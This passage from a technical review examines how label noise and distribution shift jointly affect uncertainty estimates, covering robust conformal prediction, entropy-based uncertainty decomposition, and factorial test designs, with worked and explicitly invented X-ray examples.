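and adds ε. The quantile then covers at least 1−α+ρ of the clean scores, and the shift can take away at most ρ of that. This ignores sampling error. With δ = 0.05, the level is 0.924. The half-width is 2.45 if the foreign scores are all zero and 2.91 if they are all huge, which is 15% to 36% more than necessary. Once about 7.4% of the records are extreme outliers, the range has no limit.

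Aolaritei and colleagues tested their Lévy–Prokhorov prediction sets by calibrating on clean data, then adding random noise to every pixel of the test images and changing 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the test labels to a neighbouring class. Ordinary prediction sets lost more coverage as the noise and label errors increased, while the Lévy–Prokhorov sets kept coverage at or above 90%. A χ² method also kept coverage at or above 90%, but it produced much larger sets on handwritten digits and required tuning ρ separately for each setting.

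This is one of the few experiments to combine the two flaws, but it doesn't show how they interact because it increased both together. The test data also contained wrong labels, and a set counted as correct only if it included the recorded label. Some of the increase in set size therefore went towards covering wrong labels. If the aim is to cover the correct class, wrong test labels are a reason to fix the test rather than enlarge the sets.

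On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, prediction sets with 90% coverage contained about 7 of 182 possible species and other classes. A set of that size may help an expert but doesn't identify the animal. Aolaritei and colleagues found suitable values of ε and ρ by measuring coverage with labels from the new population, and left estimating them automatically to future work.

### Using the model's own labels

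Some researchers try to learn about the shift from unlabelled inputs alone. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, note that a classifier scores every class, so the unknown true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. They use this range to bound how much a shift can reduce coverage, then choose calibration weights that make the bound small. The bound averages over all target levels from 0 to 100%, so it doesn't guarantee 90% coverage at a 90% target.

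Another approach is to calibrate on the new inputs with the model's own predictions as labels. This replaces the shift with a harmful kind of label noise. The predicted class always has the lowest score, so the threshold ends up too low. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, try to offset this by replacing the model's label with a random one whenever the model is uncertain. Random labels tend to have high scores, so they raise the threshold, deliberately using one kind of label noise to mask another.

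The target coverage was 80%. Each cell below gives coverage and the average number of labels per set. The last column uses correct labels from the new population.

| Images and shift strength | Old labels | Model's labels | Partly random labels | Correct new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, strongest shift | 24%, 0.4 | 33%, 0.8 | 53%, 2.3 | 80%, 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10, strongest shift | 30%, 0.8 | 29%, 0.8 | 78%, 4.8 | 80%, 5.1 |
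| CIFAR-100, mildest shift | 75%, 4.5 | 42%, 0.8 | 93%, 15.2 | 80%, 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100, strongest shift | 56%, 5.0 | 26%, 0.8 | 86%, 24.6 | 80%, 17.1 |

Partly random labels always gave higher coverage than the model's own labels, and Siahkali and colleagues prove that the coverage can't be lower. But the amount of randomness is tuned on the old population, so the two errors cancel only by chance. On CIFAR-100 with the mildest shift, the sets were more than twice as large as necessary. On the digits, the sets still missed almost half of the correct answers.

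Most work treats distribution shift and corrupted calibration labels separately. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026), for example, lists them as separate lines of research in its survey of related methods.

### What unlabelled data cannot provide

In July 2026, Han, Qu and colleagues proved in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that, if the shift can be anything, every method without labels from the new population faces this difficulty. To achieve 90% coverage in every class, and not only on average, such a method must make its sets needlessly large for some populations.

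The proof constructs two populations that look the same without labels. Suppose half of a new hospital's scans are of type B, on which the model finds tumours easily, and half are of type A, on which it gives tumours a low probability. In one version of the hospital, only type B scans show tumours. In the other, tumours are equally common in both types. The scans are the same in both versions, so a rule that doesn't use labels must treat both versions the same way.

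To cover 90% of tumours in the second version, the rule has to include "tumour" for at least 80% of type A scans, even if it does so for every type B scan. Including "tumour" for those type A scans is unnecessary in the first version, and they make up at least 40% of the hospital's scans. Randomising the rule doesn't help. More unlabelled scans don't help either, because they would look the same in both versions.

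The theorem still allows useful sets when something is known about the shift. Weighted conformal prediction gets around the theorem by assuming that the link between input and label is unchanged, and the robust methods do so by limiting how far the population can move. A rule that always returns every class also satisfies the coverage requirement but is useless. *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) runs into the same obstacle in practice. When the inputs of each class can change in their own way, the correct weights can't be estimated consistently without the new labels, so the method uses approximate ones.

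### Buying labels from the new population

The alternative is to pay for some labels. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use a small labelled sample from the new population without retraining the original model:

1. Split the new labelled sample in two.
2. On one half, train a second model, the audit model, to predict whether the original model's answer is right. Its inputs can include the original model's confidence and how unusual the case is.
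3. Use the audit model to correct the original probabilities. With two classes, if the original model answers "fraud" and the audit model gives that a 70% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 70% and 30%.
4. Run ordinary split conformal prediction on the other half.

Average coverage on the new population is at least 1−α for any kind of shift, because the calibration data now come from that population. This holds even if the audit model is bad. A second version of the method also controls coverage separately for the cases that the audit model labels reliable and those it labels unreliable.

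Collecting labels from the new population can be more practical than widening the prediction sets to guard against the worst case. In the half-width example, 99 correct labels would give 90% coverage on average with a half-width of around 2.14, and the developer wouldn't have to guess ε or ρ. Coverage would still vary from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

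Guaranteeing coverage in every class requires more labels. Zhou and colleagues don't provide this guarantee, but Han and colleagues propose an audit that does, with a separate threshold for each class. For 90% coverage in all classes with 95% confidence, a finite threshold requires at least 42 labelled examples per class when there are two classes, and 79 per class when there are 100. If only 1% of scans show a tumour, someone would have to label about 4,200 scans to find 42 tumours. Halving the acceptable error in the thresholds requires about four times as many labels.

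Both methods assume that the new labels are correct. With only 42 examples, Han and colleagues' audit uses the highest score as the threshold, so one wrong label can determine the size of every set for that class. If 5% of labels are wrong, the chance that at least one of the 42 is wrong is 88%. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to have several experts check each new label than to collect more labels without improving their quality.

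## Whether an uncertainty score can tell which imperfection caused it

A hospital with noisy labels needs experts to check them, while a hospital with a new kind of patient needs labelled scans from those patients. The hope is that splitting the model's uncertainty score into two parts would show which problem it has. Label noise would raise aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, and a shift in the patient population would raise epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned.

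de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, give an example with single photographs. If a model is uncertain because an object is unfamiliar, a person may recognise it. If something is hiding the object, a person can't recognise it either, and the best response is to take another photograph.

### Splitting entropy into two parts

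The most common split uses entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. In bits, it is

H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k.

A yes-or-no prediction has an entropy of 1 bit at 50% and 0 bits at 0% or 100%. The split needs several predictions for the same input, for example from the members of an ensemble. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, write it as

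entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + mutual information.

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information, which measures how much the members disagree, estimates epistemic uncertainty. Here is the calculation for two ensembles with two members each.

| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
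|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 95% and 5% | 50% | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 |

Both ensembles give an average of 50%, but for different reasons. In the second, each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.286 bits, and the other 0.714 bits of the average prediction's entropy come from disagreement between the members.

The split can mislead even in simple cases. Suppose a large ensemble's probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which statisticians often use to represent complete ignorance. The average entropy is then 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits, which leaves only 0.28 bits of the 1-bit total for the epistemic part. The split would therefore attribute most of the uncertainty to noisy data, even though the ensemble's predictions represent complete ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues explain that the aleatoric estimate is an average over the model's own possible predictions,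 so it becomes unreliable whenever there is epistemic uncertainty.

### How noise can hide a shift

The second ensemble also shows what can happen when noise and shift occur together. Suppose both members give the right answer a probability of 95% on familiar inputs, but disagree on inputs from a new population, where one gives an answer 95% and the other gives it 5%. If 20% of the training labels are flipped at random and the members learn the frequencies of the recorded labels, a probability of 95% becomes 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77%, and 5% becomes 23%.

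| Condition | Members' probabilities | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95% and 95% | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |
| Noisy labels only | 77% and 77% | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0 |
| Shift only | 95% and 5% | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| Both | 77% and 23% | 1 | 0.778 | 0.222 |

In separate tests, noise raises only the aleatoric score, and the shift raises only the epistemic score. But when both are present, the epistemic score is 0.222 bits instead of 0.714, an interaction contrast of −0.492. An alarm set at 0.3 bits would therefore detect the shift if the training labels were clean but miss it if they were noisy. If the alarm missed the shift, the developer would correct only the labels.

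This happens because the total can't exceed 1 bit when there are two classes. The disagreement already brings the total to that limit, so any increase in the aleatoric part from noise reduces the epistemic part by the same amount. More classes raise the limit but don't remove the problem, because noise that changes every member's probabilities by the same rule can never increase the mutual information and usually reduces it.

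de Jong and colleagues produced this failure with a small neural network. Their two classes were easy to separate on the left of a plot and overlapped more and more towards the right. Epistemic uncertainty should have been high beyond both ends of the training data, but it was high only on the left.

### Correlated scores

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), the first large benchmark of such splits, tested 19 uncertainty methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of them give a range of predictions for each image, so the entropy formula applies to them. The rank correlation between these methods' aleatoric and epistemic scores was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 on CIFAR-10. Ranking images by either score therefore gives nearly the same order.

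Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so models have less experience with the ambiguous ones. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this imbalance accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

de Jong and colleagues object that correlated scores don't prove that a split has failed. If noisy inputs also tend to be unfamiliar, accurate estimates of the two uncertainties must be correlated too. To judge the scores, one needs to know the true values.

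Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, created data for which they could calculate the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated numerical answers from known random processes, which gave 312 tasks. When they defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of the functions that could plausibly have produced the data, its true correlation with aleatoric uncertainty averaged 0.42. For most of the 17 methods they tested, the correlation between the two estimates exceeded the true correlation by no more than 0.15.

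They conclude that the problem is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues had reported, at least under this definition. Mucsányi is an author of both papers. The excess was larger when the definition also included the model's own error. The result also may not apply to classification, because the variance of a numerical prediction has no upper limit, so noise does not have to limit disagreement.

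### Testing each score against the other fault

A score can respond to the imperfection it is meant to detect without distinguishing it from another. Suppose a method reports the total uncertainty twice, once as "aleatoric" and once as "epistemic". If the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are independent and have equal variance, each score has a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the uncertainty it is labelled as measuring. Both scores would pass a test that checked only this correlation, although they are identical.

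de Jong and colleagues therefore also require orthogonality, which means that each score should stay the same when only the other kind of uncertainty changes. They check this with two experiments:

1. Train on between 1% and 100% of the data. The epistemic score should fall as the data increase, and the aleatoric score should not change.
2. Randomise between 0% and 100% of the training labels. The aleatoric score should rise, and the epistemic score should stay roughly constant.

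They use the model's loss of accuracy in each experiment as a proxy for the true uncertainty. The table shows the absolute value of each correlation for ensembles trained from scratch.

| Correlation | Ideal | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric score and label noise | 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Epistemic score and lack of data | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Aleatoric score and lack of data | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
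| Epistemic score and label noise | 0 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

The epistemic score on ImageNet does very well, but the aleatoric score follows the amount of data almost as closely as it follows label noise. A small but steady drift would also get a high correlation, because these correlations measure how regular a change is, not how large. For an ensemble pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10, both correlations that should be zero were at least 0.90.

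Neither experiment includes a distribution shift. De Jong and colleagues left it out because a shift can also raise the true aleatoric uncertainty, for example by making images blurry. In a separate test, they removed one class from the training data and used each score to pick out images of that class. For ensembles, both scores tended to be higher on the unfamiliar class and detected it about equally well, with an average AUROC over four datasets of 0.743 for the aleatoric score and 0.741 for the epistemic one.

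The orthogonality test also varies only one fault at a time. The two-member ensemble above would pass such a test because it fails only when both faults are present.

### How far label noise moves epistemic scores

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels with random ones and measured both scores on ordinary test images. They divided the percentage change in the epistemic score by the percentage change in the aleatoric one. A ratio of 0 is ideal, and a ratio of 1 means both scores changed by the same percentage.

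The ratio depended heavily on how the model was trained. Bayesian networks learn a range of plausible weights. Training the whole network on the noisy data gave a ratio of at most 0.04 for a compact, "low-rank" version, while a full-rank version averaged 0.11 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Keeping a pretrained network fixed and training only a low-rank Bayesian final part gave ratios of 1.83 at 10% noise and 0.74 at 50%. At 1.83, the worst case, a 10% change in the aleatoric score came with an 18% change in the epistemic one.

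Toure and Stephens suggest that the high correlations in the 2024 benchmark partly reflect its use of pretrained networks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations were even higher on CIFAR-10, where, according to de Jong and colleagues, the networks were trained from scratch. The two studies also measure different things. As noise increases, the average epistemic score can stay constant even if the score ranks individual images in the same order as the aleatoric score.

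A ratio near zero on familiar images is also a poor predictor of what happens after a shift. In the two-member example, noise doesn't change the epistemic score for familiar inputs but lowers it by 69% for unfamiliar ones.

Label noise in some classes can affect the uncertainty scores for others. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, trained networks to predict which of six proteins binds to a simulated DNA sequence. They then swapped the labels of half the examples for two of the proteins. Their score was the standard deviation of repeated predictions, a measure of disagreement that many researchers would interpret as epistemic uncertainty. The table shows roughly how many times larger the score became.

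| Method | Two mislabelled proteins | Four untouched proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 91 | 9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 28 | 12 |
| MC dropout, which switches off random units | 74 | 3 |

This is probably because all six classes share the same early layers, so wrong labels for two proteins change the features that the network uses for the other four. The mutual information also rose for the mislabelled proteins, which is consistent with networks memorising wrong labels. Noise can therefore raise or lower an epistemic score. The members disagree less if they all learn the same noisy frequencies, and more if they fit the wrong labels differently.

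A developer who saw a ninefold increase in the uncertainty score for the correctly labelled proteins might conclude that those sequences had become unfamiliar. A real shift can also raise the score. When Saran and colleagues applied a Bayesian network trained on human RNA to coronavirus genomes, its median score rose from 0.0004 to 0.17. They introduced each problem separately, so the study doesn't show how the score would change if wrong labels and unfamiliar genomes occurred together.

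Label noise also raises epistemic scores when a model learns from examples in its prompt instead of from training. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), corrupting the labels of these examples raised both scores, and the size of the epistemic increase depended on the method used to approximate the model's uncertainty.

### Modelling noise and unfamiliarity together

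Another approach is to give the model separate parts for noise and unfamiliarity, instead of splitting its prediction afterwards. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, do this with a method called HetSNGP:

1. A network turns each input into features, with a constraint that helps keep very different inputs apart.
2. A Gaussian process gives each class a score, whose variance grows with the input's distance from the training data.
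3. Another part of the network adds random noise to the scores. The amount depends on the input and can be correlated between classes, for example between dog breeds that annotators often confuse.
4. The model repeats the random draws and averages the resulting class probabilities.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. In other designs that Fortuin and colleagues tried, either part could account for the same uncertainty, and the noise part tended to account for as much of it as possible.

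"Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness" compared HetSNGP with models that had only one of its two parts or neither. ImageNet's labels contain natural errors, so corrupted ImageNet images test label noise and distribution shift together.

| Parts in the model | Accuracy, ordinary images | ECE, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | ECE, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
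| Neither | 75.9% | 0.033 | 41.9% | 0.096 |
| Noise | 77.1% | 0.033 | 42.4% | 0.111 |
| Distance | 75.7% | 0.014 | 42.0% | 0.046 |
| Both (HetSNGP) | 76.9% | 0.033 | 42.8% | 0.085 |

On corrupted images, HetSNGP was the most accurate by a small margin, but the model with only the distance part was much better calibrated. The two parts also interact. Adding the noise part raised the ECE on these images by 0.015 without the distance part and by 0.039 with it. These results are for the combined prediction, so they don't show whether the separate parts identify the cause of an error.

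Wizgall and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In their comparison of 17 methods, SNGP-Het, a similar design for numerical answers, was one of the two best at estimating both kinds of uncertainty. Its epistemic score had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the true value, and the correlations for all the methods ranged from 0.16 to 0.69.

Even so, a good epistemic score can miss a shift. In another test, Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and used the epistemic scores to pick out red ones. SNGP-Het had an AUROC of 0.976, because most red wines are chemically far from the white ones. But when they compared only red and white wines equally far from the training data, its AUROC fell to 0.547, little better than guessing. An ensemble scored 0.666. The shift was still easy to detect, since a classifier trained to distinguish red from white wines scored 0.954.

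### Scores for a single task

Many decisions don't require knowing which imperfection caused the uncertainty. If a clinic's only option is to send uncertain cases to a doctor, it needs a score that finds likely mistakes, whatever caused them. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues for starting from the decision and the loss from getting it wrong. For example, if the loss is the squared error of a numerical prediction, the right measure of uncertainty is the variance. The paper also shows that mutual information can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove, yet still help a developer choose which examples to label.

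Benchmarks partly support this view. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary single network was highly competitive for choosing which ImageNet predictions to withhold, but that ensembles were clearly better at detecting images from very different datasets. Mucsányi and colleagues likewise found that the best method depended on the task.

In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, the best detector of corrupted images was the Mahalanobis method, which measures an image's distance from the training classes. Distance-based detectors were also the most robust in the earlier experiments with noisy training labels. However, Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned the Mahalanobis method on corruption of the same strength as in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next strength. Its score was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, and its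 correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. They suggest combining two such specialised scores instead of splitting one score into parts, but a low correlation doesn't show that the pair could diagnose a mixture of noise and shift.

An uncertainty score designed for one task may need new tests when the model changes. Toure and Stephens designed a score for diabetic eye disease, where missing a severe case is much worse than a false alarm. For each severe grade, they divided the variance of the predicted probability by twice its mean, and sent the images with the highest values to a doctor. Compared with mutual information, the score reduced their measure of missed severe cases by 35% with a Bayesian network but only about 1% with MC dropout.

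A developer who needs to know the cause can check for each fault directly. Experts can recheck a sample of the training labels, and a classifier can compare old inputs with new ones, as in the wine example. Detecting a change in how inputs relate to labels still requires correct labels from the new population.

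## How to test uncertainty estimates under combined conditions

Direct checks can reveal which faults are present, but not how those faults jointly affect a model's uncertainty estimates. A team can measure the joint effect with a factorial test, which runs the model under every combination of the imperfections. It takes seven steps:

1. Name the target population and the label standard, for example next year's chest X-rays at a second hospital, graded by a majority of three radiologists.
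2. List each imperfection and the stage at which it enters.
3. Choose how severe each one will be.
4. Test every combination. Each combination is one cell of the design.
5. For each cell, report accuracy, the signed gap, a proper score such as the Brier score, and coverage.
6. Compute the interaction contrasts, with intervals.
7. If several methods are competing, check whether their ranking is the same in every cell.

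In step 2, calibration data deserve particular attention, given the harm that wrong calibration labels did in Penso's experiments.

The severities in step 3 should come from an audit where possible. If experts find that 10% of the labels are wrong, mostly on blurry images, the team should inject 10% noise, mostly on blurry images. With much milder noise, the test could miss an interaction, because interactions usually shrink faster than the separate effects. Much harsher noise could push accuracy close to guessing, where a second flaw can't lower it further. Using more severity levels also requires more cells. Three imperfections need eight cells if each is present or absent, but 27 if each has three levels, as in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*.

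### A design with eight cells

Suppose a model sorts X-rays into five grades of a disease. Some of its training labels may be wrong, some of its training images may show a different body part, and a second hospital may start to use it. To test these conditions together, the model's developers train four versions: one with clean training data, one with wrong labels, one with images of the wrong body part, and one with both flaws. They test each version at both hospitals against carefully checked labels. They use clean data from the first hospital to set the size of the prediction sets, with a coverage target of 90%.

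The results below are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model gives every image in a cell the same confidence.

| Training data | Hospital | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | Brier score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | First | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.90 |
| Wrong labels | First | 0.55 | 0.63 | −0.08 | 0.240 | 0.90 |
| Foreign images | First | 0.68 | 0.65 | +0.03 | 0.228 | 0.90 |
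| Both flaws | First | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.90 |
| Clean | Second | 0.64 | 0.56 | +0.08 | 0.253 | 0.83 |
| Wrong labels | Second | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.84 |
| Foreign images | Second | 0.68 | 0.56 | +0.12 | 0.261 | 0.81 |
| Both flaws | Second | 0.66 | 0.54 | +0.12 | 0.263 | 0.80 |

Separately, the three imperfections change the gap by −8, +3 and +8 points. With all three present, the model is overconfident by 12 points, rather than the 3 points expected if these effects added up.

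Four measures are better than one here because the gap is zero in three cells, only one of which is free of flaws. With wrong labels at the second hospital, the gap is zero because two errors cancel, but the Brier score rises from 0.228 to 0.248 and coverage falls to 84%.

The interaction contrast in the gap for wrong labels and foreign images is 0 + 0.08 − 0.03 + 0 = +0.05 at the first hospital and 0.12 − 0 − 0.12 + 0.08 = +0.08 at the second. The difference between them, +0.03, is the three-way contrast, which measures how much the change of hospital alters the interaction between wrong labels and foreign images.

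For wrong labels and the change of hospital, the contrast is zero without foreign images and +0.03 with them. A team that tested only those two imperfections, with otherwise clean data, would correctly find that their effects add, but the effects would no longer add once foreign images entered the training data.

### How many test images are needed

If a cell has n independent test images and an accuracy of a, the variance of its measured accuracy is a(1−a)/n. With a near 0.6, this is 0.24/n. A pairwise contrast adds or subtracts four such results, so its variance is 0.96/n and its standard error is

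√(0.96/n).

With 400 images per cell, the standard error is about 0.049, so a 95% interval extends almost 10 points in each direction, which is too wide to distinguish any of the contrasts above from zero. About 6,100 images per cell would reduce the standard error to 0.0125 and the interval to ±2.5 points. The same figures apply to the signed gap here, because confidence doesn't vary within a cell.

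Averaging a pairwise contrast over both hospitals divides its standard error by √2. The three-way contrast is the difference between the two hospitals' pairwise contrasts, so its standard error is √2 times that of one hospital's pairwise contrast, or 0.069 with 400 images per cell.

The team can estimate the contrast much more precisely by testing all four models on the same images. Some X-rays are easy for every model, so a batch with many of them raises all four accuracies, and most of that shared increase cancels in the contrast. If the correlation between any two models' results on the same image is ρ, the standard error is multiplied by √(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it.

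| Test images | Images per cell | Different images in all eight cells | Standard error of a pairwise contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images in every cell | 400 | 3,200 | 0.049 |
| New images in every cell | 6,144 | 49,152 | 0.0125 |
| Same images for all four models | 400 | 800 | 0.024 |
| Same images for all four models | 1,536 | 3,072 | 0.0125 |

The two hospitals have different patients, so the team needs separate images from each. If the shift were an artificial blur instead, the team could test sharp and blurred copies of the same images, which would again halve the number of images needed.

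When cells share images, the intervals must account for this. A simple way is to draw images at random with replacement, keeping each image's results together, then recompute the contrast, and repeat this many times. If some patients have several X-rays, the team should draw patients instead of images.

More test images don't reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose the second hospital raises a model's gap by an amount that varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the team trains one model on clean labels and one on wrong labels, the contrast between the two increases has a standard error of at least √2 × 2 = 2.8 points, however many images the team uses. Training five models of each kind would lower that minimum to 1.3 points.

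### When a fraction of the cells is enough

Testing only half of the eight cells saves money but can give a misleading estimate of an imperfection's effect. A balanced half would have the three cells with a single imperfection and the one with all three. In the example, the mean gap is +0.10 in the two cells at the second hospital and −0.025 in the two at the first, so the shift appears to raise the gap by 12.5 points. Its average effect in the full design is only 9.25 points. The other 3.25 points come from the interaction between wrong labels and foreign images, which this half of the design can't separate from the shift.

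With three imperfections, a half design can't test whether their effects add, because it can't separate each imperfection's own effect from the interaction of the other two, a problem statisticians call aliasing.

Testing only a fraction of the combinations works better with more factors. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a small language model using 16 of the 32 combinations, and trained the model twice with each. These 16 combinations separate the five single effects from one another and from all ten pairwise interactions. However, they mix each pairwise interaction with a three-way interaction, and repeating the runs doesn't separate the two.

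Adding a gate to the attention layers reduced the model's loss by 0.019 when it was the only change to the baseline. Across the 16 combinations, the gate raised the loss by an average of 0.0018, which is within the margin of error of 0.0043. The changes were meant to improve the model and weren't flaws in its data, but the result shows that testing one change at a time can be misleading.

The repeated runs also made the noise estimate more accurate. With a single run of each combination, Sengupta could estimate the noise only from the spread of the effects. That estimate was about six times too large, so several small but real effects looked like chance.

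The acceptable amount of aliasing depends on the question. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment on feedback to hospital staff in which researchers tested 32 of 64 combinations of six changes. According to the review, they accepted that some interactions were mixed together because they mainly wanted to screen out ineffective changes. A team that wants to know whether imperfections interact needs a stricter design.

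Running only a fraction of the cells also saves less work than it seems to when some cells need no additional training. In the X-ray design, the eight cells require only four kinds of model, and testing each one at a second hospital takes little extra work if the labels exist.

Another way to run fewer tests is to predict the results for untested combinations. Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) do this in *TestifAI* for flaws such as blur, brightness and zoom. Three flaws with six levels each, including zero, give 216 combinations, of which 125 have all three flaws. Their method runs only the tests with one or two flaws and trains a second model on the results to predict the rest. On five classification tasks, it predicted average accuracy with an error below 7% and used 60% to 80% fewer model runs.

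For flaws that act independently, Arif and colleagues predict a model's combined accuracy by multiplying its accuracies under each flaw. A model that is right on 90%, 80% and 70% of images under three separate flaws should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. Effects that follow this rule still interact on the additive scale, because the combined loss in accuracy differs from the sum of the separate losses.

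Predictions like these are useful for finding combinations to test, but they can miss the interaction a team is looking for. In the X-ray example, a team that assumed no three-way contrast and predicted the eighth cell from the other seven would get a gap of 9 points instead of 12. *TestifAI* also predicts accuracy, not calibration.

### False alarms and changed rankings

The eight-cell design has three pairwise contrasts and one three-way contrast. With four measures, that makes 16 intervals for each method. If there were no interactions and the 16 results were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one 95% interval excluded zero.

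*How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) addresses a similar problem in three stages. The researchers first screened four factors and their pairwise interactions on a subset of the data, then checked the effects they found at full scale, and finally checked them on held-out models and data. They drew conclusions only about effects that appeared in all three stages. A team testing uncertainty estimates could do the same and choose its main contrast before looking at the results.

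Step 7 needs its own comparison, because a method that is better on average may be worse in the cell that matters. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five training techniques on small photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. One technique reduced the error rate on 15 kinds but increased it on fog and altered contrast. Another helped on five and hurt on four. The paper warns that picking the best technique for each corruption from the test results doesn't show that the choice will work on new data.

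For a fair comparison, Gillis and Trappenberg recommend matching the amount of computation where possible, since training an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much as training one. For each pair of methods, the team can compute the difference in every cell on the same images, with an interval. If the intervals are wide, a change in the methods' ranking from one cell to another may be due to chance.

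### Tools for different steps

Synthetic data make it easier to create the combinations of conditions. In 2024, Franzen, Winklmayr and colleagues released *Arctique*, a collection of up to 50,000 computer-generated images of colon tissue. Their software builds a three-dimensional model of the tissue, places cells in it, cuts a slice and renders the stained result. Because the software places every cell, the correct label of each pixel is known. A user can fade the stain on the cell nuclei, add blood or corrupt a chosen share of the labels, and leave everything else unchanged.

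In one test, Franzen and colleagues found a failure that would be hard to confirm on real tissue. As they added blood, the model mistook more blood cells for eosinophils, a kind of white blood cell that also stains red. Its accuracy fell significantly, but its uncertainty barely changed. They changed the images and the labels only in separate experiments, but the same software could produce all the combinations.

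The synthetic images are less realistic than real ones. Models trained only on them gave promising results on real tissue, but this doesn't show that calibration errors carry over too. Exact labels also don't give the probability that an expert would choose each label for an ambiguous cell. Real images labelled by many annotators can help estimate these probabilities. Hofman and colleagues used annotators' votes to check prediction sets image by image. On one dataset, four conformal methods reached about 90% coverage overall, but even the best method's prediction sets included at least 90% of the votes for only 79% of the images.

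A search for harmful shifts can help to choose the severities. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) describe a method in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* that uses only data from the original population. The user names the features that might change, such as how often doctors order a laboratory test for sick and for healthy patients, and limits the size of the change. The method then looks for the worst combination of changes within that limit. Without a limit, the worst case in their example is unrealistic, because doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones.

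To search quickly, it approximates the model's average loss. For two shifts of sizes δ₁ and δ₂, the approximation is

loss ≈ b + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + ½h₁₁δ₁² + ½h₂₂δ₂² + h₁₂δ₁δ₂,

where b is the original loss and the method estimates the other coefficients from the original data. Under this approximation, the interaction contrast is exactly h₁₂δ₁δ₂. The loss can be any quantity with a value for each case, so a team could use the Brier score, or confidence minus correctness to study the signed gap.

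In a test with artificial faces, Thams and colleagues allowed 31 parameters to change at once, including how many older women are bald. A typical worst case reduced a classifier's accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, which was lower than its accuracy under any of 400 random shifts of the same size. The search for worst cases covers only features that someone has recorded and chosen, so it could not find a shift caused by a new scanner that changes how the same patient looks in an X-ray. Thams and colleagues warn that leaving out important real changes can create false confidence. Wrong labels are another risk, because a shift towards blurry images gives more weight to those images' labels, including any that are wrong.

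Structured credal learning, the framework behind the gating effect described earlier, includes the labels in the search. Venkatesh and colleagues list the plausible populations and labellers, then pair each population with each labeller. Three hospitals and two radiologists, for example, give six "worlds", the cells of a factorial design. A mixture of these worlds can't have a higher average loss than the worst of them, so testing the six is enough to find the worst case. The same approach can also be used to train a model to do as well as possible in its worst world.

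The framework measures disagreement between annotators directly instead of assuming its size. With ten annotators and a fixed population, about 375 items are enough to estimate the highest disagreement rate between any two annotators to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. If two radiologists make the same mistakes, they never disagree, so this measurement would miss their errors. The guarantees cover only the worlds on the list, and they apply to the model's loss, not its calibration. Venkatesh and colleagues have tested the theory only on synthetic data.

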